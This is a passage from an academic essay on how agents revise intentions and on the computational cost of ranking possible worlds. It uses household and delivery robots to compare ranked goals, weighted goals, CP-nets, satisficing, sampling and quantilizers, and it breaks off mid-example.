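*Intention as Commitment toward Time* drops the ranking and focuses on when the agent will act. It opens with a household robot, Bobby, whose first version abandons each task when someone gives it another. The second puts off every task until just before the deadline, so an unexpected delay keeps it from reaching the shops in time. The third schedules its tasks but cannot reschedule them, and is still cleaning the house when it should be buying dinner.

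An intention in this account is a pair (a, t), an action and the time at which to do it. A planner decides which intentions to adopt, and a database keeps them compatible with the agent's beliefs. The set of intentions is coherent if the agent's beliefs leave open some course of events in which the conditions for all the intended actions are met. Bobby may intend to buy food without yet believing that it has enough money, as long as it does not believe that it has too little. If Bobby believes it can afford either food or cleaning equipment but not both, it cannot coherently intend to buy both.

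Suppose Bobby has a set I of intentions and the planner sends a new one, i. The revised set I′ must satisfy five postulates:

1. I′ is coherent.
2. If i is coherent by itself, I′ contains i.
3. If I and i are coherent together, I′ contains all of them.
4. I′ contains nothing except i and members of I.
5. Bobby cannot restore any discarded intention without making I′ incoherent.

Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and cook in an hour, and someone tells it to buy cleaning equipment in an hour instead. It can't afford both purchases or do two things at once, so it drops both old intentions and keeps only the new one. It does so even if dinner matters far more than cleaning, because the postulates don't include desirability.

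When Bobby learns something new, it revises its beliefs first, without regard to its intentions, which prevents wishful thinking. It then repairs its intentions if necessary. If they are still coherent with the new beliefs and no new intention has arrived, it keeps all of them. This resembles the persistence result for a shrinking menu, in which a consistent chooser keeps its intentions when one of its best worlds survives. But Bobby keeps its intentions if any course of events that fits them survives, even after a better one appears.

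The fifth postulate resembles Grant and colleagues' parsimony, but it doesn't depend on how many intentions are kept. Suppose a new intention fits with intention a, or with b and c together, but not with a and either of the others. The postulate lets Bobby keep either a alone or both b and c. When the benefits are equal, parsimony requires the agent to keep b and c.

Coherence without a ranking can also commit an agent to things it would never choose. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment in two hours, and the only way to afford both is to rob a bank in between. The two intentions are coherent because Bobby can carry out both in some course of events. Since every such course includes the robbery, the database may imply that Bobby will rob the bank, however much it would prefer not to. The planner has to detect this and withdraw one of the purchases, so it needs information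 about which outcomes are worse than a house without cleaning equipment.

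## What it costs to rank possible worlds

Bobby's planner can rule out the bank robbery only if it can tell that robbing a bank is worse than living in a dirty house. The delivery robot can make such comparisons using its table of eight utilities. With twenty yes-or-no facts instead of three, the table would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. If the robot took a millisecond to work out each utility, filling the table would take about 17 minutes. With forty facts, it would take about 35 years.

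Whether an agent needs the whole table depends on which of four tasks it has to do:

- Evaluating means working out the utility of one given world.
- Comparing means deciding which of two given worlds is better, or that they tie.
- Optimising means finding a best world on the menu.
- Ranking means putting all the worlds in order.

An agent that can evaluate worlds can also compare them, and an agent that can compare them can find the best one, or rank them all, by making enough comparisons. This may take far too long, though, and sometimes there is a faster way to find the best world that does not help with comparing two others.

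### Counting comparisons

To find the best world by pairwise comparison, the robot goes through the menu, comparing each world with the best so far and keeping the better one. With n worlds, this takes n − 1 comparisons. If there are no ties, no method based on comparisons alone can use fewer, because every world except the winner must lose at least one comparison. Twenty facts give 1,048,576 worlds, which require 1,048,575 comparisons.

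Without ties, n possible worlds can be ranked in n! different orders. Each comparison of two worlds has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Any method that always finds the right order by comparing pairs therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. Twenty true-or-false facts give 2²⁰ worlds, or about a million, for which this minimum is about 19.5 million comparisons.

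To make a single choice, the robot only has to find a best world on the menu. As it goes through the menu, it can also keep a list of the worlds that tie for best. That list is C(S), which is all the simple definition needs.

A full ranking is useful when the robot must choose from many menus, because it can take the highest-ranked world in each new menu without comparing any worlds again. Ranking a million worlds takes about as much work as nineteen separate searches through all of them. If a typical menu has only 1,000 worlds, the ranking starts to save work after about 19,500 menus, provided the robot's desires stay the same. If the value of recharging keeps moving between 3.9 and 4.1, some of the ranking will be out of date before the robot has used it.

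### Ranked goals

Instead of storing every world, an agent can keep a few statements and work out the ordering from them. In the agent programs of Souza and colleagues, each goal has a numbered rank, and goals with lower numbers are more important. The agent compares two worlds rank by rank, starting with the most important, until it reaches a rank where one world satisfies every goal and the other does not. The world that satisfies them all is better. If there is no such rank, the worlds tie.

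Four goals, each with its own rank, come close to the robot's ordering:

1. Deliver the parcel.
2. Do not deliver it late.
3. Recharge.
4. Avoid the toll road.

The ranked goals give w1 ≻ w3 ≻ w2 ≻ w4 ≻ w5 ≻ w6 ≻ w7 ≻ w8, which is the same order as the utilities give, except that the two ties are broken. However, no number of lower goals can outweigh a higher one. If the robot could run ten errands worth 1 each by skipping the delivery, the errands would have the higher total utility, but the ranked goals would still rank the delivery first.

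Dastani and van der Torre, in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, rank conditional desires. A desire of the form "if x, then y" is unreached when a decision's expected consequences include x but not y. To compare two decisions, the agent finds the most important desire that only one of them leaves unreached, and prefers the other decision. Under this rule, the robot's desire to recharge if it makes no delivery counts against w7 and w8 but not w1. They point out that their logic specifies which decision is optimal but doesn't provide a way to find it.

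With ranked goals, the agent can find a best world by checking whether any world satisfies all the goals at rank 1, then whether any also satisfies those at rank 2, and so on, skipping any rank whose goals cannot all be added. Each check is a case of propositional satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in at least one world. This problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. The agent needs only one check per rank, but even one may take too long.

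### Weighted goals

The robot's original utilities come from weighted goals, and the four weights (5, 3, 1 and −4) replace the eight entries in the table. The robot evaluates a world by adding up the weights that apply, and compares two worlds by comparing their sums. Both remain easy with hundreds of facts.

Finding the best possible world can be computationally hard. Suppose a robot can carry any number of several hundred parcels, each worth 1, but some pairs damage each other, and carrying both parcels in such a pair subtracts 2 from the total. The robot should never carry a damaging pair, because leaving one of the two behind loses 1 and avoids a loss of at least 2. In its best world, it therefore carries the largest set of parcels that do not damage each other. Finding this set is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the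 class NP, which includes satisfiability.

If the goals do not interact and every combination is possible, the robot can include every goal with a positive weight. But limiting which combinations are possible can make the problem hard again. If the parcels differ in value and mass, and the robot can carry only so many kilograms, finding the most valuable load is the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard.

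### Goals that allow a planner to discard plans early

An ordering with no known structure gives a planner very little help. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, describe the extreme case, in which the planner can only find out which of two outcomes is better. It must build two complete plans, work out all their outcomes, discard the worse plan and start again. It can't judge a half-finished plan, and comparing plans doesn't show how to improve them.

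Most planning programs of the time avoided this by using all-or-nothing goals. Haddawy and Hanks surveyed 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s and found that 55 of them counted a plan as successful if the goal held at the end. A program can work backwards from such a goal to the actions that would achieve it, but the goal can't express a deadline that the agent may miss slightly, or a preference for the cheaper of two successful plans. Maximising the chance of reaching the goal is the same as maximising expected utility only if utility has just two values, one for success and one for failure.

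Their own model keeps the goals but allows partial success and counts resources. In its simplest form, the utility of a complete course of events h is

U(h) = k₁U₁(h) + … + kₙUₙ(h) + kᵣUᵣ(h)

where each Uᵢ measures how well h satisfies goal i, Uᵣ measures the use of resources, and the k's are weights. The general model relies on mutual utility independence, which requires that the agent's preferences about any group of goals and resources, including its attitude to risk, do not depend on how the rest turn out. The simple sum needs a still stronger condition, without which the formula also contains products.

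The robot's goals of delivering and recharging are not independent, since recharging is good only if the robot doesn't deliver. Haddawy and Hanks treat interacting goals as parts of a single goal. Here, delivering only is worth 5, doing both 4, recharging only 3 and doing neither 0. Avoiding the toll road adds 1 in every case, so the robot can optimise it separately from the combined goal. It then considers 4 + 2 = 6 values instead of 8, which saves little. But if twenty facts fall into ten independent pairs, it considers 40 values instead of 1,048,576.

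This structure also lets a planner calculate an upper limit on the value of an unfinished plan. Suppose the robot already has a plan that leads to w1, worth 6, and is considering one that begins with recharging. The combined goal can then contribute at most 4 and the choice of road at most 1. The new plan cannot be worth more than 5, so the robot can discard it without working out the rest. PYRRHUS, one of the planners that Haddawy and Hanks describe, calculates upper limits goal by goal in this way.

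Independence and stable preferences can greatly simplify the ranking when a goal extends over time. In one example, an agent delivers up to ten tons of tomatoes at each of 17 hourly points between 8 a.m. and midnight. Counting whole tons, there are 11¹⁷ possible delivery records, or about 500 quadrillion. With independence between hours and a stable preference for tonnage, the agent can rank them using only 17 weights and one function for the value of a delivery.

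Independent goals may be impossible to achieve together. For example, a truck may have to reach a depot by noon and arrive clean when the only road is muddy. The value of a clean truck need not depend on when it arrives, so the goals can be independent in the required sense. But the planner can't choose the best result for each goal separately, and still has to search for a combination of results that is achievable.

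### Conditional preference networks

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) uses preference statements that hold "all else being equal", such as preferring white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a diagram with an arrow from each fact to the facts whose preferred values depend on it. The facts with arrows leading to a given fact are its parents, and each fact has a table that gives its preferred value for every combination of its parents' values.

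The robot's CP-net has one arrow, from delivering to recharging, and three tables:

- Delivering is better than not delivering.
- If the robot delivers, not recharging is better. If it does not deliver, recharging is better.
- Avoiding the toll road is better than using it.

If the arrows do not form a cycle, the agent can find the best world in one sweep by setting each fact to its preferred value after setting its parents. The robot chooses to deliver, then not to recharge, then to avoid the toll road, which gives w1. This works because changing the facts in the same order leads from any other world to w1, and no change makes the world worse. With twenty facts, the sweep takes twenty steps.

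The sweep also works when circumstances fix some of the facts. If the free road closes, the robot sets the toll-road fact first and then fills in the others, which gives w3. But it does not work for every menu. If only w1 is missing, no single fact has a fixed value, so the robot cannot exclude w1 by fixing facts in advance.

Comparing two given worlds can be much harder than finding the best one. A CP-net entails that x is better than y when a chain of changes to single facts leads from x to y and makes the world worse at every step. The robot's net ranks w2 above w6 because giving up the free road leads from w2 to w4, and then giving up the delivery leads to w6. No such chain connects w3 and w5, so the net doesn't rank them, although their utilities are 5 and 4. The net leaves six of the 28 pairs of worlds unranked, and only two of those six are ties in the original table.

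In a larger net, a chain may be long and may have to change the same fact more than once. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, collect results on how hard it is to find out whether one world is better than another:

- Comparison takes polynomial time if the diagram is a polytree, meaning that it contains no loop even when we ignore the direction of the arrows. The robot's net is a polytree.
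- Comparison is NP-hard for yes-or-no facts even if the diagram has no cycles and at most one directed path between any two facts.
- Comparison is PSPACE-complete for a more general form of CP-net that allows cycles and incomplete tables. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The PSPACE result comes from *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014), which also shows that checking whether such a set of statements avoids ranking worlds in a circle is equally hard. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) describes comparison as NP-complete for nets with yes-or-no facts and at most one path between any two facts. It adds that nobody had established whether the problem stays within NP when there are several paths.

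These results concern what the statements entail. An agent that accepts any complete ranking that fits the statements can compare worlds quickly. It lists the facts with parents before children, finds the first fact on which two worlds differ, and prefers the world with the better value for that fact. Boutilier and colleagues use this method to prove that every CP-net without cycles has a complete ranking that fits its statements. If the robot lists delivery, recharging and the toll road in that order, it gets the same ranking as from its four ranked goals.

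But the toll road has no parents, so the robot could equally put it first. It would then rank w7, where it comes home with the parcel and gets utility 1, above w3, where it delivers the parcel and gets utility 5. Both rankings fit every statement in the net. Where the net doesn't settle the ranking, the quick method adds trade-offs that the robot has never expressed, and some may be badly wrong.

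Fargier and Mengin also discuss lexicographic preference trees, which store an order of importance explicitly and can vary it from branch to branch. To compare two worlds, an agent follows the tree down from its root until it reaches a fact on which they differ. This is fast, but the tree may be exponentially large. An agent might still build one in advance if it expects to make many comparisons. Fargier and Mengin call this knowledge compilation, and the rationale is the same as for ranking a million worlds once in order to choose from thousands of menus.

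CP-nets can also grow large. If the preference about recharging depended on all nineteen other facts, its table alone would have 524,288 rows. The following comparison ignores this problem and assumes that every combination of facts is an available option.

| Representation | Comparing two worlds | Finding a best world |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranked list | look up two positions | read the first entry |
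| Ranked goals | check the goals in order | one satisfiability check per rank |
| Weighted goals | compare two sums | NP-hard in general |
| CP-net without cycles | NP-hard in general, polynomial for polytrees | one sweep through the facts |

### Faster reasoning with a restricted language

Souza and colleagues make ranked goals tractable by allowing only conjunctions of simple facts and their negations, such as "deliver and do not recharge". Their algorithm goes through the ranks from most to least important, adding each rank's facts to a list. It skips a whole rank if that rank contradicts itself or anything already on the list. The algorithm takes time of order n³m², where n is the size of the set of goals and m is the size of the largest formula.

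The restriction prevents the robot from stating how its goals interact. "Do not deliver late" means "do not both deliver and recharge", which is not a conjunction of simple facts. The robot could adopt "do not recharge" as a goal instead. Combined with the goals of delivering and avoiding the toll road, this would lead to w1. But if delivery became impossible, the same goals would lead to w7, worth 1, instead of w5, worth 4.

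Skipping a whole rank can also drop a goal that is still achievable. Suppose the goals of delivering and avoiding the toll road share a rank, and the robot learns that the free road has closed. Since it can no longer avoid the toll road, it drops both goals, although it could still deliver.

Souza and colleagues also claim that checking whether the agent believes or desires a formula takes polynomial time for any formula made of conjunctions joined by "or". This claim is too strong, because an agent with no particular beliefs believes only formulas that are true in every world. Recognising such formulas in this form is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial method for it. The claim does hold for formulas made of simple disjunctions joined by "and".

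In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) give the agent rules instead of a ranking of whole worlds. Each rule has a condition and a list of acceptable outcomes in order of preference. For example, on Saturdays Alice would like to visit John, or if she can't, to visit her parents, or failing that, to watch a film at home. Her goal is the first outcome on the list, and her intention is the first one that does not conflict with her beliefs. When she learns that John is away, she intends to visit her parents. Governatori and colleagues claim that working out these attitudes has linear complexity, so doubling the size of the problem roughly doubles the work.

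Two such rules serve the robot well in simple cases. One lists delivering ahead of recharging, and the other lists the free road ahead of the toll road. They lead the robot to w3 if the free road closes and to w5 if delivery becomes impossible, which in each case is the best world available.

However, the rules rank single outcomes, not combinations. Suppose the robot can reach the customer by the free road only if it recharges first, and lateness now lowers a world's value by 5 instead of 4. Then w2 is worth 4 and w3 is worth 5. Delivering and taking the free road are both still possible, so the rules select both, and the robot ends up in w2. Someone could add a rule for this case, but only after noticing the problem. If two rules conflict directly, neither produces a preferred outcome unless the agent also has a priority between them.

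### When no program can find the best world

An agent choosing among finitely many worlds can complete all four tasks if it has enough time. With infinitely many worlds, optimising may be impossible even if comparing is trivial.

Suppose the worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the robot delivers only in the even-numbered ones. It cares only about delivering, so every even world has utility 1 and every odd world has utility 0. For any computer program M, let the menu contain world 1 and, if M stops after exactly n steps, world 2n. The robot can check whether any even world 2n is on the menu by running M for n steps. The best world on the menu is world 2n if M stops after n steps, and world 1 if M never stops. A program that could find the best world on every such menu could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

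The economist Alain Lewis reached a similar conclusion in 1985 for rational choice functions on a wide class of infinite menus. *Computable Preference and Utility* (1999), by Marcel Richter and Kam-Chau Wong, is about how the orderings a machine can compute relate to the utilities it can compute. If the worlds are in a numbered list and one program can compare any two of them, another can compute utilities by going through the list and giving each world a fraction between those of its nearest neighbours in the ranking so far, or the same fraction as a world it ties with. In the example with program M, the robot fails because of the search through the menu.

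### Choosing by checklist

Perhaps an agent can choose as if it had ranked a million worlds without doing nearly that much work. The economists Michael Mandler, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti argue for this in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (2012). Their agent has a checklist of desirable properties. It takes the first property and keeps only the options that have it, unless none do, in which case it keeps them all. It then repeats this with the next property on the options that remain.

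They show that choosing in this way is nearly equivalent to maximising utility. With k properties, an agent can distinguish up to 2ᵏ levels of desirability, so twenty are enough for 1,048,576 levels. The robot has six levels of utility and needs only three properties:

1. The robot delivers or recharges.
2. It delivers, and it recharges only if it avoids the toll road.
3. It avoids the toll road or delivers late, but not both.

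On the full menu, the first property leaves w1 to w6, the second leaves w1, w2 and w3, and the third leaves w1. If w1 is missing, the first two properties leave w2 and w3. Neither has the third property, so the robot keeps both. The checklist reproduces the robot's choices from every menu, including the ties.

This is a good reply to the claim that an agent must store a complete ranking to choose consistently. But a short checklist may not be simple. It is a set of ranked goals with one formula at each rank, and the formulas may be complicated. For example, nobody would want the third property for its own sake, and we can find it only by working back from the eight utilities.

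If the ordering of about a million worlds is arbitrary, each property on the checklist may be an arbitrary set of worlds, with no description much shorter than a table of about a million yes-or-no entries. Twenty such tables contain about 21 million entries, while specifying the order directly takes about 19.5 million yes-or-no answers, so the checklist saves no information. The checklist helps when the properties are simple, which again depends on the structure of the agent's desires.

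### Ranking propositions instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues that agents do not need to assign utilities to worlds. He rejects the view that utility is a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. On that view, an agent that cares about beauty has to work out how much beauty there is from the positions of particles. The robot's worlds avoid this difficulty because they describe only deliveries, charging and roads.

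Demski's other example is harder to avoid. An agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does, and it has endless days in which to press it. To compute the utility of a world, a program has to search for a day on which the agent presses the button, and if there is none, the search never ends. No program can therefore compute this utility function, although the preference is easy to understand.

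Demski proposes assigning values directly to propositions, following a theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. The values must fit together with the agent's probabilities. For any propositions E and A,

U(E) = [P(E ∧ A) U(E ∧ A) + P(E ∧ ¬A) U(E ∧ ¬A)] / P(E)

provided that none of these probabilities is zero. The agent can then value its prospects without searching through an endless future. Suppose it begins with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will press it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. Its prospects are worth 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to ⅓, and the value of its prospects falls to about −3.3. After two such days the value is −6. Pressing the button at once would be worth 10.

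Some such problems are still uncomputable. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. In general, no program can calculate the exact probability that the machine ever presses the button.

There are also far more propositions than worlds. The robot's eight worlds give 2⁸ = 256 propositions, one for each set of worlds, and a million worlds give 2 to the power of a million. The agent saves effort only if it values just a few propositions, and those values still have to be coherent. Demski accepts that maintaining coherence can be very difficult. He suggests a looser standard based on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computation. It requires only that nobody can easily exploit the agent's expectations through a series of bets.

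The value of a proposition also depends on what the agent expects itself to do. Suppose the robot thinks it will deliver with probability p and avoid the toll road with probability ½, and treats the three facts as independent. Recharging is then worth 3.5 + p, and not recharging is worth 0.5 + 5p. If p is ½, recharging is better, by 4 to 3, even though the robot does not recharge in its best world. Not recharging is better only when p is above ¾. If the robot has settled on delivering and trusts itself to do so, p is 1, and it can reject recharging by comparing 4.5 with 5.5.

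## Approximate orderings and the intentions they produce

An agent that lacks the computing power to rank every world, or to search them all for the best one, can use a rule that takes less computation. It might rank the worlds roughly, which gives it an approximate ordering. Or it might choose a world that is good enough, which requires an approximate choice function and perhaps no ordering. The delivery robot needs neither, because its eight utilities fit in a table. It is a good test case because we know that, under the full ordering, it intends to deliver, to avoid the toll road and not to recharge.

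### Ignoring small differences

An agent with a tolerance ε accepts every world whose utility is within ε of the best on the menu:

C_ε(S) = {x ∈ S : u(x) ≥ max over y in S of u(y) − ε}

With a tolerance of 1.5, the robot accepts w1, w2 and w3, which are worth 6, 5 and 5. The robot makes the delivery in all three worlds, but the charger and the toll road vary, so it intends to deliver and leaves those two undecided.

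If w1 then becomes unavailable, the best remaining utility is 5 and the robot accepts anything worth at least 3.5. This now includes w4 and w5, both worth 4. The robot makes no delivery in w5, so it no longer intends to deliver, even though it would deliver in w2 and w3, which are still available. Under the full ordering, it would have kept this intention.

The choices satisfy α, because removing worlds can only lower the bar, but they violate β, because the robot accepts both w2 and w4 from the smaller menu but accepts w2 and not w4 from the larger one. Indifference within a tolerance isn't transitive, as the cups of coffee showed. The robot ignores the differences of 1 between w1 and w2 and between w2 and w4, but not the difference of 2 between w1 and w4. If worlds are removed but one of the best stays on the menu, the bar still doesn't move, so the agent accepts no new worlds and keeps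 its intentions.

Rounding avoids the problem. If the robot rounds every utility up to the next multiple of 1.5, then w1, w2 and w3 all count as 6, while w4 and w5 count as 4.5. The resulting ordering is complete and transitive, with extra ties, so β holds. When w1 disappears, the robot accepts only w2 and w3 and still intends to deliver. But the boundaries are arbitrary, so a world worth 4.6 beats one worth 4.4, which ties with one worth 3.1.

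### Unranked pairs and missing interactions

Suppose the robot knows only that a late parcel lowers a world's value by somewhere between 2 and 6, instead of the 4 in the original table. It could rank one world above another only when the first is better at every figure in that range, which produces a partial ordering. The value of w2 could be anything from 3 to 7, so neither w1 nor w2 ranks above the other. Each of the other six worlds ranks below at least one of these two.

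If the robot accepts the unbeaten worlds, w1 and w2, it intends to deliver and to avoid the toll road. It has no intention about recharging, which is the only one of the three questions that depends on the missing figure. β fails here too, because w3 becomes unbeaten alongside w2 if w1 drops out. The robot then loses its intention to avoid the toll road, even though w2 is still available.

An additive ordering leaves out the interaction. The robot makes no deduction for lateness, so it values w2 at 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 and chooses it. Since w2 is really worth 5, the robot loses 1 of the 6 it could have had. It also intends to recharge, the opposite of what it intends under the full ordering. If w2 is missing, the robot values w4 at 8 and prefers it to w1, so it intends to use the toll road as well and loses 2 instead of 1.

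The additive ordering is complete and transitive, so the robot's choices always satisfy both α and β, even though the robot is wrong about recharging.

### Taking the first good enough option

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon described an agent that sets an aspiration level and takes the first option it finds that meets that level. He called this satisficing. Because a tolerance depends on the best utility on the menu, an agent using one has to know or estimate that utility, whereas a satisficer can choose without it. Simon also let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

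With the level at 4.5, the robot chooses whichever of w1, w2 and w3 it comes to first, and in each case it intends to deliver. Its other intentions depend on the order of search. If it reads its table from the top, it chooses w1 and intends not to recharge. If it reads from the bottom, it chooses w3 and intends to use the toll road. If it starts with w2, it intends to recharge.

If the robot always searches in the same order, and takes the best world it has seen when none reaches the satisfactory level, an ordering rationalises its choices. The satisfactory worlds come first, in order of search, and the rest follow by utility. This ordering no longer rationalises the robot's choices if the order of search depends on the menu, as it would if the robot always began with whichever road was clearest that morning.

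### Choosing from a sample

An agent can also draw a few worlds at random and take the best of them. If each draw is independent, the probability that the best of n worlds is in the top fraction q of all worlds is at least

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

because every draw misses the top fraction with probability 1 − q. For the top 1%, 299 draws all miss with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495, so the best of them is in the top 1% with a probability of just over 95%. The total number of worlds does not appear in the formula. The same 299 draws are enough for a thousand worlds or for 2³⁰⁰.

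This guarantee concerns rank, and a highly ranked world may still have little utility. Suppose that only one of the 1,048,576 worlds made from twenty facts contains a delivery, and that this world has a utility of 5 while every other world has a utility below 1. The top 1% then contains the world with the delivery and about 10,000 worlds without one. The chance that 299 draws include the world with the delivery is about 0.03%, so the robot will almost certainly intend something else and lose more than four-fifths of the utility it could have had.

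The draws must also come from the menu. Setting twenty facts by tossing coins produces many combinations that no plan would bring about. If one combination in a thousand is achievable, the robot needs about 299,000 draws to get 299 achievable worlds, and it has to check each draw to see whether any plan leads to it.

Sampling plans instead of worlds ensures that each sample leads to a world the robot can reach. The philosopher John Pollock still rejects this approach in *Evaluative Cognition*, arguing that an agent can't make progress by generating plans at random because there are too many candidates. The formula shows that a large number of candidates isn't a problem by itself. But if almost every random plan achieves nothing, most of the plans in the top 1% achieve nothing either.

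Sampling also makes intentions vary from one occasion to the next. If the robot draws three of its eight worlds without repeats, there are 56 possible samples. It intends to deliver after 49 of them. It intends to recharge after 20 and intends not to after 31. In the other five, w2 and w3 tie for best, so it has no intention either way about recharging. A robot that samples afresh each time therefore can't be described by a choice function, which returns one answer for each menu.

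A quantilizer deliberately chooses from a top fraction of its options. Jessica Taylor proposed this design in 2016 for artificial agents whose utility function may contain mistakes, since a mistake may give a bad option the highest score. The agent starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of it. The expected harm that the utility function overlooks is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent drew from the whole base distribution. If the robot's eight worlds are equally likely and q is 3/8, it picks one of w1, w2 and w3. Before the draw it intends only to deliver, as it does with a tolerance of 1.5.

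| Rule | Worlds accepted | Deliver | Recharge | Avoid toll road | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ordering | w1 | yes | intends not to | yes | holds |
| Tolerance of 1.5 | w1, w2, w3 | yes | open | open | fails |
| Rounding up to multiples of 1.5 | w1, w2, w3 | yes | open | open | holds |
| Partial ordering, cost of lateness unknown | w1, w2 | yes | open | yes | fails |
| Additive ordering | w2 | yes | yes | yes | holds |
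| Satisficing at 4.5 | first found of w1, w2, w3 | yes | depends on search | depends on search | holds if the search order is fixed |

### Close in utility, different in intention

The robot intends to deliver under every rule in the table because that intention has the largest margin. The quick test for an intention compares the best world in which it succeeds with the best in which it fails, and the margin is the difference between their utilities. On the full menu, the margin is 2 for delivering and 1 each for avoiding the toll road and for not recharging. Unless p is true in every world on the menu, an agent with a tolerance of ε intends p exactly when the margin for p is greater than ε. A tolerance of 1.5 therefore preserves the intention to deliver and removes the other two. When w1 disappears, the margin for delivering falls to 5 − 4 = 1, and the robot loses that intention too.

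A similar result holds for an agent that ranks worlds by estimated utilities û. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than δ. Let x* be the best world and x̂ the world that looks best. Then

u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − δ ≥ û(x*) − δ ≥ u(x*) − 2δ

so the agent loses at most 2δ, and it keeps any intention whose margin is greater than 2δ. Errors of less than 1 can't shake the robot's intention to deliver, while its other two intentions are safe only from errors of less than 0.5. The additive ordering is wrong by 4 about w2 and w4, so this result protects none of the three.

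Two worlds can therefore be arbitrarily close in utility and still involve different intentions. If w2 were worth 5.99, choosing it would lower the robot's utility by only 0.01 but would still reverse its intention about recharging. Such a small difference may hardly matter to the robot, but a depot manager who has to allocate the charging points needs to know what the robot is going to do.

### Do bounded agents need approximate orderings?

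The argument that they do runs as follows:

1. An agent forms intentions by choosing among the worlds open to it according to how desirable they are.
2. A realistic agent cannot find the best of these worlds by its full ordering in the time it has.
3. It has to act anyway.
4. It must therefore use some standard that is cheaper to compute than its full ordering and still reflects desirability.
5. Such a standard is an approximate ordering.

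The first premise is the account of intention being examined, and Sen's point about inescapable decisions supports the third. The second is true of only some agents. An agent whose desires form a conditional preference network without cycles can find the best of a million worlds in twenty steps, if every combination of facts is available.

Step 4 depends on there being a standard that takes less computation to meet. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have argued, in a series of papers from about 2007 onwards, that there may not be one. Many models of thought that would require impossibly long computations are also NP-hard to approximate, which undermines psychologists' common defence that people only approximate them. Two of the robot's problems with several hundred parcels show how much the difficulty of approximation can vary. If the robot faces a limit on total weight,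 fast methods can guarantee a load within 1% of the best value. If instead some pairs of parcels damage each other, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even 1% of the best value in every case, unless P = NP.

Van Rooij and Todd Wareham also distinguish approximating the value of the best solution from approximating its structure, or what it consists of. An agent whose intentions matter needs the structure, and a method that gets close in value may be far off in structure. Van Rooij's group recommends looking for features that make real situations easier than the worst case. For the parcels, one such feature might be that few pairs damage each other.

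The move from step 4 to step 5 is also open to doubt, since an agent might choose well without any ordering. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, distinguishes explicitly rational choices, which an agent makes by calculating and comparing, from implicitly rational ones, which are the best available however the agent made them. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with the same tastes may choose well without comparing options. Doyle recommends implicitly rational methods for artificial agents because they should need less computation.

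The essay *On Goal-Models* goes further and questions whether some goals should be described by a global ranking at all. An architect designing a cathedral has a sense of how its parts should fit together and may be able to tell what would bring the design closer to that ideal. But she may have no meaningful score for how far two failed designs fall short of it, or for a gamble between them. Similarly, a rocket fixed on a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

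This works best near the goal. The essay's example of someone far from a goal is a school student who wants to run a major company. She first has to choose among plans by comparing how likely each is to succeed. *On Goal-Models* traces the standards for such choices to another process of steering, in which people keep their lives in line with their idea of who they are, but it describes this process only in outline.

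A reader's comment on the essay gives a more concrete example, the decision transformer, a program that learns to predict what happens in recorded games. To play, it predicts the player's next move given that the player will win, then makes that move. It has no utility function and takes little compute to run. But it does not reliably make the move most likely to win, partly because it may predict that its own later moves will be poor.

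These examples show that an agent does not need to store or consult an ordering. Its choices can still fit an ordering if they satisfy α and β, even when they come from a list of habits. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that bounded agents need approximate choice functions, which is weaker than step 5.

### When the better approximation looks irrational

Some agents can have either an ordering or a good approximation to what they want, but not both. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) proves a result of this kind for choice under risk. The agent makes n decisions, such as whether to buy each of n shares, and each decision offers a few lotteries. She cares about the whole list of outcomes. She can combine any option in one decision with any option in another, so the difficulty doesn't come from budget limits. With k options in each decision, there are kⁿ combinations,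 but the description of the menu grows only in proportion to n.

Camara calls choices rational if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function, and tractable if a computer can make them in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. The agent must be able to handle every menu of two lotteries as well as every menu of the kind just described. If she is also indifferent to swapping the outcomes of any two decisions, and P ≠ NP, then rational and tractable choice requires a utility function that is a plain sum:

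u(x) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)

Such an agent can make each decision as if the others did not exist, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. The requirement is strict, since an investor who cares only about her total income meets it only if she is risk-neutral.

Some interactions are possible if we drop the assumption about swapping and replace P ≠ NP with a stronger conjecture. We can represent the decisions as a network, with a point for each decision and a line between any two that interact. Camara shows that this network must be sparse, in the sense that however we merge neighbouring points, the largest group in which every point has a line to every other can grow no faster than the logarithm of n. The robot's network has a single line, between delivering and recharging. The robot can decide whether to recharge if it delivers and whether to recharge if it doesn't, and then decide whether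 to deliver.

Many ordinary objectives don't fit these limits. Suppose an investor faces 100 decisions and values her winnings at the square root of the number of bets she wins. Exactly one of 102 equally likely events will occur. In decision n, she can bet on event n or on the pair of events 101 and 102.

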